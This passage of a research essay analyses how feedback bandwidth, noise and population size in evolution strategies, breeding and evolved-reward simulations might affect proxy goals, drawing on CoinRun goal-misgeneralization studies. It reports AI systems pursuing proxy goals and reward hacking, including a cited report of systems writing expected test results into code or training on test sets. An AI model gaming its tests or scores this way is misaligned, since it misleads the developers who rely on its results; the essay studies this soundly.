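The perturbation size σ sets how far the copies are from the parent, and the step size α scales the update. In their main experiments, Dailey and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, on small Sudoku puzzles and an arithmetic game. They used N = 30, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005.

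To see how much of the update is useful, let *g* be the gradient of the reward at the parent and ‖*g*‖ its steepness. Each random direction splits into *u*ᵢ, its component along the gradient, and a sideways remainder in the other *d* − 1 dimensions. If the reward is a straight slope with no curvature, then

Rᵢ = R(θ) + σ‖*g*‖*u*ᵢ + σξ · ξᵢ

where ξᵢ is luck, another standard bell-curve number, and σξ is the size of the noise in each reading. The two random parts are independent, so their variances add, and the z-score is

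Zᵢ = (σ‖*g*‖*u*ᵢ + σξ · ξᵢ) / √(σ²‖*g*‖² + σξ²)

The update moves the parent along the gradient by α times the average of Zᵢ*u*ᵢ. Since *u*ᵢ² averages 1 and ξᵢ*u*ᵢ averages 0,

expected movement along the gradient = α · σ‖*g*‖ / √(σ²‖*g*‖² + σξ²)

The sideways part of a perturbation has no connection with its z-score on a straight slope. In each of the *d* − 1 sideways dimensions, the update averages N random numbers of variance 1, which leaves a standard deviation of α/√N. By Pythagoras, the total is

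typical sideways movement = α · √((*d* − 1)/N)

The first formula doesn't contain N and the second doesn't contain σξ, so population size changes only the sideways movement and noise reduces only the useful movement. When the noise variance is three times σ²‖*g*‖², the variance due to real differences along the gradient, the useful movement is α/√4, or half what it would be without noise. At that noise level, one fitness reading carries about 0.2 bits.

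The first formula assumes that the population's average and spread are known exactly. Estimating them from the sample reduces the useful movement by less than 3% when N = 30 but by 44% when N = 2, so N does affect the signal in very small populations.

For 7 billion parameters and N = 30, the sideways part is √(7 × 10⁹/30), or about 15,000, times the useful part, even without noise. The step is within a hundredth of a degree of perpendicular to the gradient. Making the two parts equal would take about 7 billion copies. The imbalance is much smaller in the small networks typical of evolutionary simulations. With 1,000 parameters and no noise, the sideways part is about ten times the useful part at N = 10 and about three times at N = 100.

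### When sideways movement matters

On a straight slope, sideways movement doesn't reduce fitness, so the expected improvement per step is almost the same for 30 copies as for 3,000. A larger population makes each step more reliable because it reduces the random variation in movement along the gradient. The table shows this model's results for two population sizes.

| Noise variance ÷ variance along the gradient | Expected useful movement | Chance that a step helps, N = 8 | Chance that a step helps, N = 30 |
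|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | α | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | α/2 | about 91% | over 99% |
| 99 | α/10 | about 60% | about 70% |

Real reward landscapes curve, and there the wandering has a price. Dailey and colleagues add curvature to the model and find that the expected gain per step is roughly

α*c*‖*g*‖ − (α²/2N) · K

where *c* is the fraction of the noise-free signal that survives and K is the total downward curvature over all directions. A larger population shrinks the second term. Once that term is small, adding more copies gains almost nothing.

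They tested this by returning to saved stages of the Sudoku run and drawing 30 independent updates at each of several population sizes N. The average improvement rose with N and levelled off at about N = 30, while the length of the update kept falling. A convolutional network with 60,000 parameters, trained on handwritten digits, showed the same pattern.

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that larger models lost less reward from using a small population on school maths problems. After 300 updates, the reward with N = 16 trailed the reward with N = 64 by 0.035 in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, by 0.005 at 1.5 billion and by 0.003 at 3 billion. If the ratio of sideways to useful movement alone determined the population needed, larger models would need larger populations. Three models and one task are weak evidence of a trend, but they count against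 using √(*d*/N) alone to choose a population size.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) uses much the same geometry to argue that plain ES is ineffective and unstable on large language models because the irrelevant movements accumulate. They do accumulate. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026), which derived the same split independently, found that total drift in two language models came within about 4% of the random-walk prediction. Whether this ruins training depends on how much the sideways movement harms performance, which the formulas don't determine. Dailey and colleagues' models improved despite the drift.

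The perturbation size also affects how much noise matters. Dividing the top and bottom of the signal formula by σ gives

α‖*g*‖ / √(‖*g*‖² + σξ²/σ²)

so larger perturbations make real differences stand out better against the luck. Curvature limits this, because distant copies differ in reward for reasons unrelated to the slope at the parent. In Dailey and colleagues' model, the best σ grows with the fourth root of the noise variance, so 16 times the noise variance calls for perturbations twice as large. An experimenter who adds noise but re-tunes σ for each condition will partly undo the treatment.

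At a well-chosen σ, every copy can be worse than the parent while the parent keeps improving, which is the paradox in the paper's title. The perturbations are large enough to damage the network, but those that point toward higher fitness damage it less, and the weighted average keeps what they have in common. The Sudoku model also improved, but more slowly, when each update followed only the best of 30 perturbations, scaled down to the length of a normal update. An algorithm that accepts a mutant only when it beats its parent would make no progress at that σ.

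### The same result from animal and plant breeding

Breeders worked with the effect of noise long before anyone trained networks this way. They split a measured trait into a heritable value and environmental noise, as *An Alternative to the Breeder’s and Lande’s Equations* sets out. In the form given by *Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles*, the breeder's equation for one round of selection is

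response = *h*² · *i* · σp

The response is the change in the average heritable value. σp is the standard deviation of the measured trait, and the heritability *h*² is the share of that trait's variance that is heritable. The selection intensity *i* is how many standard deviations the chosen parents' average lies above the population average.

Suppose the heritable values have a standard deviation of 10 points and the higher-scoring half of the population breeds, so *i* is about 0.8. Without noise, the next generation gains 1 × 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. Adding noise with three times the heritable variance doubles the measured standard deviation to 20, so the chosen parents appear to be 16 points above average. But only a quarter of the measured variance is heritable, so the next generation gains 0.25 × 0.8 × 20 = 4 points. Heritability falls by a factor of four, but the gain only halves because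 the noise also doubles the measured spread.

The agreement with ES is exact when the fitness function is linear. The heritable standard deviation corresponds to σ‖*g*‖ and the selection intensity to α/σ. Substituting them gives a response of α*c*‖*g*‖, which is the first term of Dailey and colleagues' formula. Their settings give a selection intensity of 0.5, which is weaker than breeding from the better half of the population.

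Breeders can recover some of the loss by repeating measurements. Averaging three independent readings of each candidate would cut the noise variance to the level of the heritable variance and raise the gain from 4 points to about 5.7. Breeders can also raise *i* by testing more candidates or choosing fewer of them, so an experiment that varies population size can change selection intensity too. Keeping the best 10 of 20 gives an intensity of about 0.8, and keeping the best 10 of 100 gives about 1.7, so the second population would improve faster mainly because selection was harsher. To isolate the effect of population size, the experimenter has to keep the surviving fraction constant.

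### The smallest error that selection can correct

In a genetic population, sideways wandering is drift. Kucharavy and colleagues give the example of a forest fire that kills the deer whose mutation helped them digest grass better. Such chance events matter most in small populations.

Let N be the population size and *s* the fraction by which a variant raises or lowers its carriers' fitness. Selection mostly determines the variant's fate when N*s* is well above 1, and drift mostly does when N*s* is well below 1.

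When half the population carries a variant, selection changes its frequency by about *s*/4 per generation, always in the same direction. Random sampling, or drift, changes it by about 1/(2√N), in either direction. The total change from selection grows in proportion to time, while the change from drift grows only as the square root of time, so selection overtakes drift after roughly 4/(N*s*²) generations. It has to do so within about N generations, because by then drift alone would eliminate the variant or spread it to everyone.

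Suppose a mutation introduces a small reward error, so its carriers spend a little time on something useless and leave 0.1% fewer offspring. With N = 100, N*s* is 0.1. Selection would need about 40,000 generations to overtake drift, but drift fixes or eliminates the variant within a few hundred. With N = 10,000, N*s* is 10, and selection overtakes drift in about 400 generations, long before drift could fix or eliminate the variant.

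The standard formula for the chance that a single new mutant eventually takes over a population with one copy of each gene is

P = (1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−2N*s*))

with *s* negative for harmful variants. When N = 100, the reward error takes over 0.90% of the time, compared with 1% for a mutation with no effect at all. Selection can hardly see it. When N = 10,000, the error is about 24 million times less likely to take over than a neutral mutation.

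Fitness noise also shifts this threshold. If a fixed fraction of the population breeds, a variant that changes the heritable score by a small amount *a* has *s* ≈ *i* · *a*/σp. In the breeding example, an error that lowers the score by 0.0125 points has *s* = 0.001 without noise and 0.0005 with it. In a population of 1,500, N*s* falls from 1.5 to 0.75, which moves the error across the threshold. Doubling the population would restore N*s*, but the average response to selection would still be half as large. An experiment could use this to separate the effects of noise and population size, because a larger population offsets the effect of noise on the removal of small errors but not on the overall speed of improvement.

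ES has no exact counterpart to this threshold, because its parameters vary continuously and no variant ever permanently replaces the others. In any single weight, the effect of a weak but constant slope eventually exceeds random drift. For a weight with an average share of the gradient, this takes about *d*/(N*c*²) steps, which is roughly 230 million for a 7-billion-parameter model with N = 30 and no noise. The Sudoku run improved the model in only 500 steps, during which the typical weight moved almost entirely at random.

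## Why narrower feedback might produce more proxy goals, fewer, or no change

Most of the errors that noise and drift leave in a genome just make an agent less competent, but the argument from evolution is about errors in what an agent pursues. Proxy-goal divergence measures the effect of these errors as the amount of the selected outcome an agent forgoes by pursuing its proxy goal in conditions where the two call for different behavior. An agent that gets lost also scores badly, so a test has to show that the agent is still competent and is using its competence to pursue something else.

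One can argue that narrower feedback would produce more proxy goals, fewer, or the same number. A concrete case makes the arguments easier to compare, and the best-known one comes from a video game.

### The CoinRun experiments

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by touching a coin, which is worth 10. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) changed the game so that during training the coin was always at the far right, by the end wall. Their agents trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, using PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method.

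When the experimenters then put the coin in random places, the agents still crossed the levels skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This happened with all ten random seeds. In this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong thing.

A further test showed that one training run had produced two different proxies in the same agent, which makes it hard to say what the wrong goal was. PPO trains an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which predicts future reward. The critic predicted the most reward at the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot that the critic rated highest.

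Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer, and higher percentages reduced it further. But a proxy can survive some counterexamples. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the top right corner. Going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese, yet the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

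### Why there might be more

Genetic drift allows errors in the reward function to persist in a population of N individuals if they reduce an individual's offspring by less than roughly 1/N. Suppose a genome makes sugar slightly too rewarding. This error has little effect in the old environment, where sugar is scarce, but might reduce offspring 20 times as much in a new environment where sugar is plentiful. With N = 100, an error that reduces offspring by 1% in the old environment can persist, and it would reduce them by 20% in the new one. With N = 10,000, the corresponding reductions are 0.01% and 0.2%. Smaller populations should therefore have larger hidden errors.

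Drift has no preferred direction, however, so it should make some populations too fond of sugar and others not fond enough, rather than giving them all the same crude goal. Mutation might add a direction, because it can more easily break a circuit that checks whether food is nourishing than build one. Small populations would then lose their finer checks first and keep the simple attraction to sweetness.

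Sparse feedback could also favour proxies that occur more often than the intended outcome. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to open chests with keys, in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key, though half were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that agents pick up keys more often than they open chests, so collecting keys is easier to learn as a goal. More frequent feedback about the intended outcome would reduce that advantage. But experimenters often make feedback denser by rewarding intermediate steps, and a bonus for every key would teach the agents to collect keys instead of opening chests.

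The human genome has about 3 billion bases, or 750 megabytes at two bits each, which is too little to list the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. It can build circuits that respond to signals available from birth, such as sweetness, warmth and pain. To reward "having surviving descendants" directly, a circuit would have to locate that concept in an adult brain, where each person's learning has stored it slightly differently. It is much easier to reward sensations that used to accompany reproduction.

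This is a good explanation of why evolved goals are crude, but it does not depend on feedback bandwidth. If a genome cannot represent descendants, no amount of information about fitness will change that. Better feedback could only improve the balance among the crude rewards the genome already encodes. An experiment that shortens the genome while narrowing the feedback would mix up the effects of the two changes.

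Finally, narrow feedback slows correction when the environment changes. Let the best setting of some reward move by *m* each generation, and let selection close a fraction β of the remaining gap. The gap stops growing when selection removes as much as the environment adds:

β · gap = *m*, so gap = *m*/β

If noise halves β, the gap doubles. If the loss of fitness grows with the square of the gap, which is typical near an optimum, the loss quadruples.

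This applies only while the outer loop is still running. In a test like CoinRun, the designers move the coin after training ends, so even a faster optimizer can't adjust to the change. When environments alternate, a slow optimizer can even do better, because it settles on a reward function that works tolerably well across all of them, while a fast one keeps refitting to the latest.

### Why there might be fewer

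The 1/N threshold applies to small advantages as well as small disadvantages. If a flaw in the score that drives selection slightly over-rewards some useless behaviour, chance outweighs that advantage in a small or noisy population, just as it outweighs the disadvantage of a small error.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured reward in a way its designer did not intend. The score itself is faulty, whereas the CoinRun agents learned the wrong goal from a correct score. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) argues that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps between a training objective and the true one, which makes the quality of the training objective more important. That claim is about the model's ability, so extending it to the amount of feedback is an inference, but a plausible one, since an optimizer has to detect an advantage before it can reinforce it.

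Narrower feedback makes the outer loop a weaker optimizer, so agents may hack the reward less only because they have learned less of everything, including the skills that hacking requires. To rule this out, an experiment has to show that narrow-feedback agents hack less than broader-feedback agents with the same measured score. Matching the scores requires training the narrow-feedback agents for longer.

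Averaging over a population might also protect against some exploits, because ES improves the average score of its perturbed copies, not the score of the parent alone. Suppose an exploit scores 10 points but needs such precise weights that only 5% of perturbed copies can still perform it, and the rest score zero. Its average is 0.5. A legitimate strategy that scores 6 points and still works in 95% of copies averages 5.7, so ES should favor it even though the exploit has the higher peak score.

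But not all exploits are fragile. "Keep running right" is about as robust as a policy can be, and probably more robust than a policy that has to recognize a coin and steer towards it. Averaging favours behaviour that survives perturbation, whether or not that behaviour is intended. This effect comes from the size of the perturbations, while the number of copies only determines how accurately ES estimates the average. So it isn't strictly an effect of narrow feedback, although real comparisons between ES and GRPO will include it.

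### Why nothing might change

When the coin is at the end of every training level, an agent whose goal is to get the coin and an agent whose goal is to go right earn the same score every time. The scores therefore carry zero bits about which goal the agent has, no matter how many evaluations there are. The prediction of no change is the most clear-cut of the three because it follows from the definition of information.

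Language models show the same ambiguity. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions that are all labelled correctly but whose answer is always A. The trained model selects answers by position instead of content, and its behaviour also changes on kinds of data it never trained on.

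When two goals earn the same scores in training, something other than the scores determines which one an agent pursues. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes. They trained 108 agents, some in one stage and some in two, to reach objects with particular shapes and colours, then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single desirability score per object, fitted to most of the pairs, predicted which object an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

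Brown and Young also found that the order of training mattered. Attractions from the first stage persisted after the second, even when they no longer brought any reward. If both goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the second goal's new features. This is a problem for a strict prediction that narrower feedback would change nothing. The final scores may carry no information about the proxy, but narrower feedback could still alter which features an agent learns first, and these early attractions can last.

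When goals earn equal reward, the choice of optimizer can also affect which one training selects. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to answer half the time as "Alice" and half the time as "Bob". Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses questions labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. They then ran reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions but fell from 40% to zero on B questions, which were the same questions with a different label. Training had selected Alice's policy, including her refusal of B questions, which was never scored.

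Their accompanying proof covers a simplified mixture of fixed policies. Let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be the shares of two policies that earn the same top reward *r*, while the mixture as a whole averages *r̄*. Under policy-gradient training, their ratio changes at the rate

d/d*t* log(*w*₁/*w*₂) = (*w*₁ − *w*₂)(*r* − *r̄*)

The policy that starts ahead therefore pulls further ahead, even though its reward is no higher. Under selection in a very large population, each policy's share grows in proportion to its advantage over the average. The advantages are equal, so the ratio between the shares stays the same.

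The difference can be large. Suppose a proxy policy starts with a 20% share, the intended policy with 10%, and a useless policy that earns nothing with 70%. By the time the useless policy is down to 1%, the policy gradient has raised the ratio of proxy to intended from 2:1 to about 14:1, while selection has left it at 2:1. In a small population, drift would eventually eliminate one of the two. The proxy would survive in about two-thirds of runs, so the average over many runs wouldn't change, but individual runs would vary much more.

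In this toy model, gradient training produces more of the proxy than selection does, but it would have produced less if the intended policy had started ahead. Neither result depends on how much information the reward carries, so an experimenter who simply compared selection with a policy gradient could mistake the difference for an effect of bandwidth. A comment on *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe* raises a similar worry about evolution, that rerunning it under similar pressures might produce equally fit creatures whose values differ so much that a world one of them would choose would be nearly worthless to another.

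### Rare cases that tell the goals apart

Exact ties between proxy and target are a special case, and bandwidth can matter once even a few training cases separate the two. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out when such cases are too few to rule out the proxy. If scores range from 0 to 1 and pursuing the proxy loses true reward on only a fraction α of the training levels, an agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest. Its average score is therefore at most α below the best possible. If training can stop anywhere within ε of the best score, it can stop at this agent whenever α ≤ ε.

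For example, suppose 2% of the levels distinguish the proxy from the target, and an agent pursuing the proxy scores nothing in them. An optimizer that gets within 1% of the best score cannot have settled on the proxy, but one that stops 5% short might have. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute ε to limited optimization in general. Narrow feedback is a plausible reason for an optimizer to stop short, though they don't make that connection. The theorem also shows only that the proxy is possible, since some agents within 5% of the best score pursue the target.

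In their experiments, a simulated mouse looked for cheese that was usually in a corner, looked for cheese that was usually on a dish, or collected keys to open chests. Agents trained with ordinary PPO misgeneralized unless at least about 10% of levels were telling in the corner and chest mazes, or about 1% in the dish maze. Much longer training made agents slightly more robust in the dish maze. This fits the idea that ε matters, but the effect was small, and longer training adds updates without adding information to each one.

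Choosing the levels had a much larger effect. Methods that look for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the achievable score, and train on those, all worked in the corner maze when only 1% of the original levels were telling. The most flexible method, given the exact achievable score for each level, worked in every maze at every non-zero fraction tested, down to one level in 100,000. When it had to estimate that score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the chest maze, because agents there rarely reached high scores by chance. For a fixed number of evaluations, the choice of levels can matter more than how many bits each evaluation returns.

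These results suggest that narrower feedback produces more proxy goals under some conditions and makes no difference under others. If no cases distinguish the target from its proxies, feedback can't identify the target at any bandwidth. If a great many cases do, even a poor optimizer should find it. In between, narrower feedback should leave more proxies in place, so a simulation that never varies the share of these cases could easily miss the effect.

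### Whether fitness is a target at all

Kaj Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that genetic fitness measures how strongly selection acts, rather than being a definite selected outcome like touching the coin. Sotala imagines a breeder who prefers pale moths. In one generation the gene variant for paleness goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the variant for darkness goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The breeder is selecting for paleness, and the fitness figures only measure how strongly. They would be calculated the same way if birds did the selecting.

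In the wild, the favoured trait also keeps changing. Soot from factories made dark peppered moths harder for birds to find, and cleaner air later favoured pale ones again. Some bacteria evolve a resource-intensive toxin and its antidote. They lose both once all their competitors are immune, then evolve them again when no bacteria have the antidote. Sotala argues that humans were selected for many particular desires, including the desires to have sex, have children and look after them, and that they still have those desires. Foragers limited their families by infanticide and neglect long before modern contraception. An AI system trained consistently for one thing might therefore stick to it better than humans have stuck to fitness.

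In the comments, one reader replied that moth colours are not chosen at random. Pale moths become common when they survive and reproduce better, as do dark moths, so reproduction explains both changes. The breeder, by contrast, picks a colour first and then arranges who reproduces. The reader compared natural selection to training a program to play Go against other programs. A tactic stops earning rewards once opponents learn to counter it, but the program is rewarded for winning throughout. Besides, the warning about AI requires only that drives persist while their effect on reproduction changes, not that the target be fixed.

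Sotala accepted that version and said the post was aimed at a stronger one, in which humans have abandoned everything they were selected for. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* makes a related distinction. It treats the claim that people trade fitness off against other values as uncontroversial, and argues separately that if an AI valued goodness only as much as humans value fitness, a future run by that AI would not be particularly good.

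I think the reply refutes the claim that there is no target, but Sotala is right that unchanged desires count as a kind of stability. A simulation should record both whether agents' desires change and whether they leave offspring, because an evolved agent could seek sugar exactly as its ancestors did and leave none. That agent would be perfectly consistent by Sotala's standard but completely divergent by the reply's.

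### Separating bandwidth from indirect control

Sugar also shows that feedback bandwidth cannot fully explain proxy goals. Suppose selection, with an enormous population and no fitness noise, tuned the reward for sweetness perfectly for a world where sweet things are fruit. If the next generation grew up among sweet shops, each child would learn from the same reward to eat sweets. Better feedback during earlier selection would not have prevented this.

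This is Pope's point about separate training runs. It concerns indirect control, where the outer loop sets only how an agent learns. Under direct control, the outer loop adjusts the finished behaviour. Natural selection on animals with brains combines indirect control with narrow feedback, and ordinary gradient training combines direct control with wide feedback, so the two differ in both factors.

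| Feedback and control | Example | The argument from evolution predicts | The critics predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, indirect | Selection on the genomes of animals that learn | Proxy goals | Proxy goals, because of this arrangement |
| Wide, indirect | Gradients traced back through a lifetime of learning | Proxy goals | Proxy goals if indirect control is to blame, fewer if narrow feedback is |
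| Narrow, direct | Evolution strategies applied to the weights of a finished policy | Proxy goals | Few if indirect control is to blame, more if narrow feedback is |
| Wide, direct | Gradient descent with a detailed error signal | Proxy goals in cases that training did not cover | The fewest |

Yudkowsky's version of the argument predicts much the same result in every row, since it relies only on many goals fitting the same training cases. Pope's objections predict differences between rows. His point about separate training runs attributes proxy goals to indirect control, while his point about white-box optimizers attributes them to poor access to the parameters. These two explanations predict the same results for natural selection and for gradient training, but different results for the two rows in between.

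The case of wide feedback with indirect control is mostly confined to research. Pope cites Model Agnostic Meta Learning, a method that trains a network's starting weights so that it learns new tasks quickly. The method used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner loop as on the outer one, but later researchers removed almost all of the inner loop and got about the same performance. Pope takes this to suggest that developers have little reason to copy evolution's arrangement. This evidence doesn't show which goals such systems would acquire.

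CoinRun comes closest to the row for narrow feedback and direct control. PPO adjusted the policy directly with gradients, but the reward arrived at most once per level. The agents still learned a proxy, and they did no further learning in the test levels, so proxy goals can arise without indirect control. We can't tell from this result whether a richer signal would have helped, but with the coin in the same place every time, the zero-bit argument implies that more information of the same kind would not have.

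When feedback is wide and direct, the commonly reported problem is reward hacking. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test results into their code or training on the test set. A system that pursues the score may show almost no proxy-goal divergence, because training selected for the score, but its goal would still differ from what the developers wanted. If widening the feedback turned proxy-seekers into score-seekers, divergence from the selected outcome would fall while reward hacking rose, and an experiment that measured only one of them would be misleading about the other.

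## Simulations of evolved agents that learn within a lifetime

In CoinRun, people chose the reward, and the agents learned the wrong goal from it. When agents evolve, the reward itself can be wrong. The simulations closest to natural selection evolve either inherited rewards or a network's starting weights, and each agent then learns within its lifetime.

Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan built an early model with both loops in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Each of 1,000 individuals has 20 switches, and only one combination of settings is any use. A gene fixes a switch on, fixes it off or leaves it open. During its life, an individual tries up to 1,000 random settings of its open switches, and its fitness is

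1 + 19*n*/1,000

where *n* is the number of tries left when it finds the right combination. With 15 switches fixed correctly and five open, it needs about 2⁵ = 32 tries. With ten open, it needs about 1,000. Children inherit the open switches but not the settings their parents found.

Without learning, only one combination in about a million scores above the minimum, so all 1,000 individuals usually have the same fitness and selection can't favor any of them. Learning makes their scores vary, so an inner loop can raise feedback bandwidth while feedback density stays at one score per lifetime. But these individuals have no goals, so the model can't produce a proxy goal.

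David Ackley and Michael Littman added inherited goals in 1991. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) describes the two networks their agents inherit. One has fixed weights and turns what the agent senses into a reward. The other starts from inherited weights and learns which actions earn that reward.

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto asked in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) which reward function would serve fitness best. Their answer is the R that maximizes

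E[F(*h*)]

where *h* is the life history of an agent that learns from R, and F is the fitness of that history. In one of their worlds, an agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and fitness counts only the time it spends not hungry. The best reward function they found still made thirst unpleasant, because a learner with a short life needs the hint. They found such functions by trying nearly all the candidates, which is very slow, as the survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out. A reward that differs from fitness is therefore not always a mistake. It can be the best that selection could do for a limited learner, even with no noise and no drift.

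### Kanagawa and Doya's foragers

In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) let rewards evolve without an explicit fitness score. The simulated world is a flat walled box holding up to 100 pieces of food, which grow back in random places. Round agents move with a left and a right motor and sense what is in front of them. They gain one unit of energy from each piece of food and use 0.001 units per step to stay alive. Movement raises the total use to between 0.002 and 0.003 units per step.

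Each agent inherits two numbers, which set its reward at every step:

reward = *w*(food) × food eaten + 0.01 × *w*(move) × force of movement

Each agent starts life with a random network, so it inherits no behaviour, and trains the network on this reward with PPO, the method used in CoinRun. At each step it may reproduce, with a chance that rises with its energy, or die, with a chance that rises with hunger and age. A child takes 40% of its parent's energy and a slightly mutated copy of the two weights. The experimenters tuned the chances of reproduction and death to keep the population at around 130 to 150. They ran the baseline world five times, for 300 to 400 generations each.

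Both weights began near zero. The food weight became positive in all five runs, mostly above 4 on a scale with a maximum of 10. The movement weight became slightly negative in three runs, which saves energy, and strongly positive in the other two. Agents in those two runs found it rewarding to push hard whether or not they reached food.

### Drift, a learning aid or a proxy goal

Drift could explain the split. By the 1/N rule, a population of 140 can keep errors that reduce an agent's offspring by up to about 0.7%. Even larger reductions are hard to distinguish from chance. In a stable population, agents average one child each, and chance gives the number of children a standard deviation of at least one. A reward that reduced an agent's offspring by 10% would lower the average by only 0.1.

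Mutation could also supply large positive weights quickly. Kanagawa and Doya drew mutations from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces big jumps. At their setting, about one birth in 80 changes a given weight by more than 1. One lineage can then take over a population of this size within a few hundred generations. The results show the last 5,000 agents of each run, but those agents are mostly close relatives, so there are effectively only five independent outcomes.

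Pure drift should sometimes produce strongly negative weights too, but no baseline run ended with one. This is weak evidence by itself, since two large weights would both be positive a quarter of the time by chance. But the asymmetry has an obvious explanation, which is that an agent with a strongly negative weight on moving starves, while one with a strongly positive weight wastes energy but still runs into food.

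Kanagawa and Doya suggest that the positive weight helps newborns. A young agent that has never eaten has no food reward to learn from, but a reward for movement gets it exploring. This would be the kind of learning aid that Singh and colleagues described, though it might hinder the agent once it knows how to forage.

In another of their worlds, the food was clustered in one corner and moved to the next after agents had eaten 1,000 pieces. Agents ate about as much as in the baseline world, but the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs. So selection probably does affect the sign of this weight in some worlds. But five runs is a small sample. If each run had a 40% chance of a positive weight, as in the baseline, all five would lack one about 8% of the time.

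How harmful the movement reward is as a proxy depends on how many descendants agents lose by pursuing it where movement no longer leads to food. Kanagawa and Doya do not report that figure or compare the offspring of the two kinds of agent. Energy was tight in their simulations. When they raised the energy needed for movement by half, five of ten populations died out within about a million steps, and doubling it killed all ten. But these populations had barely begun to evolve, so the extinctions don't show how many descendants agents lose because of an evolved movement reward.

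The most likely explanation is a mixture of selection and chance. Selection rules out a strong dislike of movement but only loosely limits how much agents like it, so where each population settles depends on chance. Larger populations would test this. Drift would be weaker, so if one mode leaves more offspring, the runs should agree more often.

In another set of runs, the experimenters added a poisonous food that took away about half a unit of energy and that agents could tell apart from normal food. Agents in most runs evolved a positive reward for eating it. This reward encouraged behavior that lowered their energy in the same world where it evolved, and it has no obvious use in learning. It isn't a proxy for anything either, since eating poison never went along with reproducing. It looks like an error that selection failed to correct, as expected when drift is strong. The populations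 survived because their reward for normal food was larger. Rewards for a less nutritious food, which provided a fifth of a unit of energy, ranged from negative to positive.

Kanagawa and Doya also varied the size of the world while keeping the food supply the same. In the smallest world, agents ate four and a half times as much per step and their rewards hardly evolved. They attribute this to weaker selection. Fewer generations may also have contributed, because these agents lived much longer and every run had a fixed number of steps. The experiment changed how easy life was for the agents, but did not separately vary population size or the randomness of births.

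A follow-up, *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), adds predators. Prey usually evolve a negative reward for being near predators, but a positive one can also evolve, along with a reward for being near other prey. In one pattern, a sociable group with little fear lived alongside a more fearful group, which later replaced it. This replacement is better evidence that a reward reduces fitness than a plot of reward weights would be, because the two kinds of reward competed in the same world. Fear did not evolve in response to stationary pits, which were also dangerous.

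### Rewards that parents revise

*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) comes closer to measuring how much harm a bad reward does. Each run starts with 100 agents, called Ents, which eat plants, mate and live for up to 200 seconds. Their reward has seven parts, including eating (coefficient 0.3), reproducing (1) and picking up coins (0.3). Coins are useless, and collecting them takes time away from food and mates.

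A child inherits a revised copy of its mother's coefficients. For each part of the reward except pain, the mother compares the amount she has collected with the amount expected at her age. She passes on a slightly higher coefficient and a higher expectation if she has collected more, and lower ones if she has collected less.

Bailey then tested how ents coped with an oversupply of coins. Ents with fixed behaviour could survive 30 coins every ten seconds but always died out at 50. In the main experiment, the supply began at 10 and rose steadily, reaching 107 after 10,000 seconds in the slower version and 150 in the faster one. The table gives the number of populations that survived.

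| What could change during the run | Slower rise | Faster rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned behaviour | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned behaviour and body genes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learned behaviour and rewards | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Learned behaviour, rewards and body genes | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

More learning with the same reward only delayed the collapse, from about 5,000 to 7,900 seconds on average in the faster version. When mothers could revise the rewards, the coin coefficient fell to 0.03 or 0.04, and the Ents left many coins on the ground.

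Like the taste for sugar, the coin reward did serious harm only once the thing it rewarded was plentiful. Extinction does measure divergence from fitness, though crudely. Because Bailey put the coin reward in by hand, the experiment tests how populations get rid of a bad reward, not how they acquire one.

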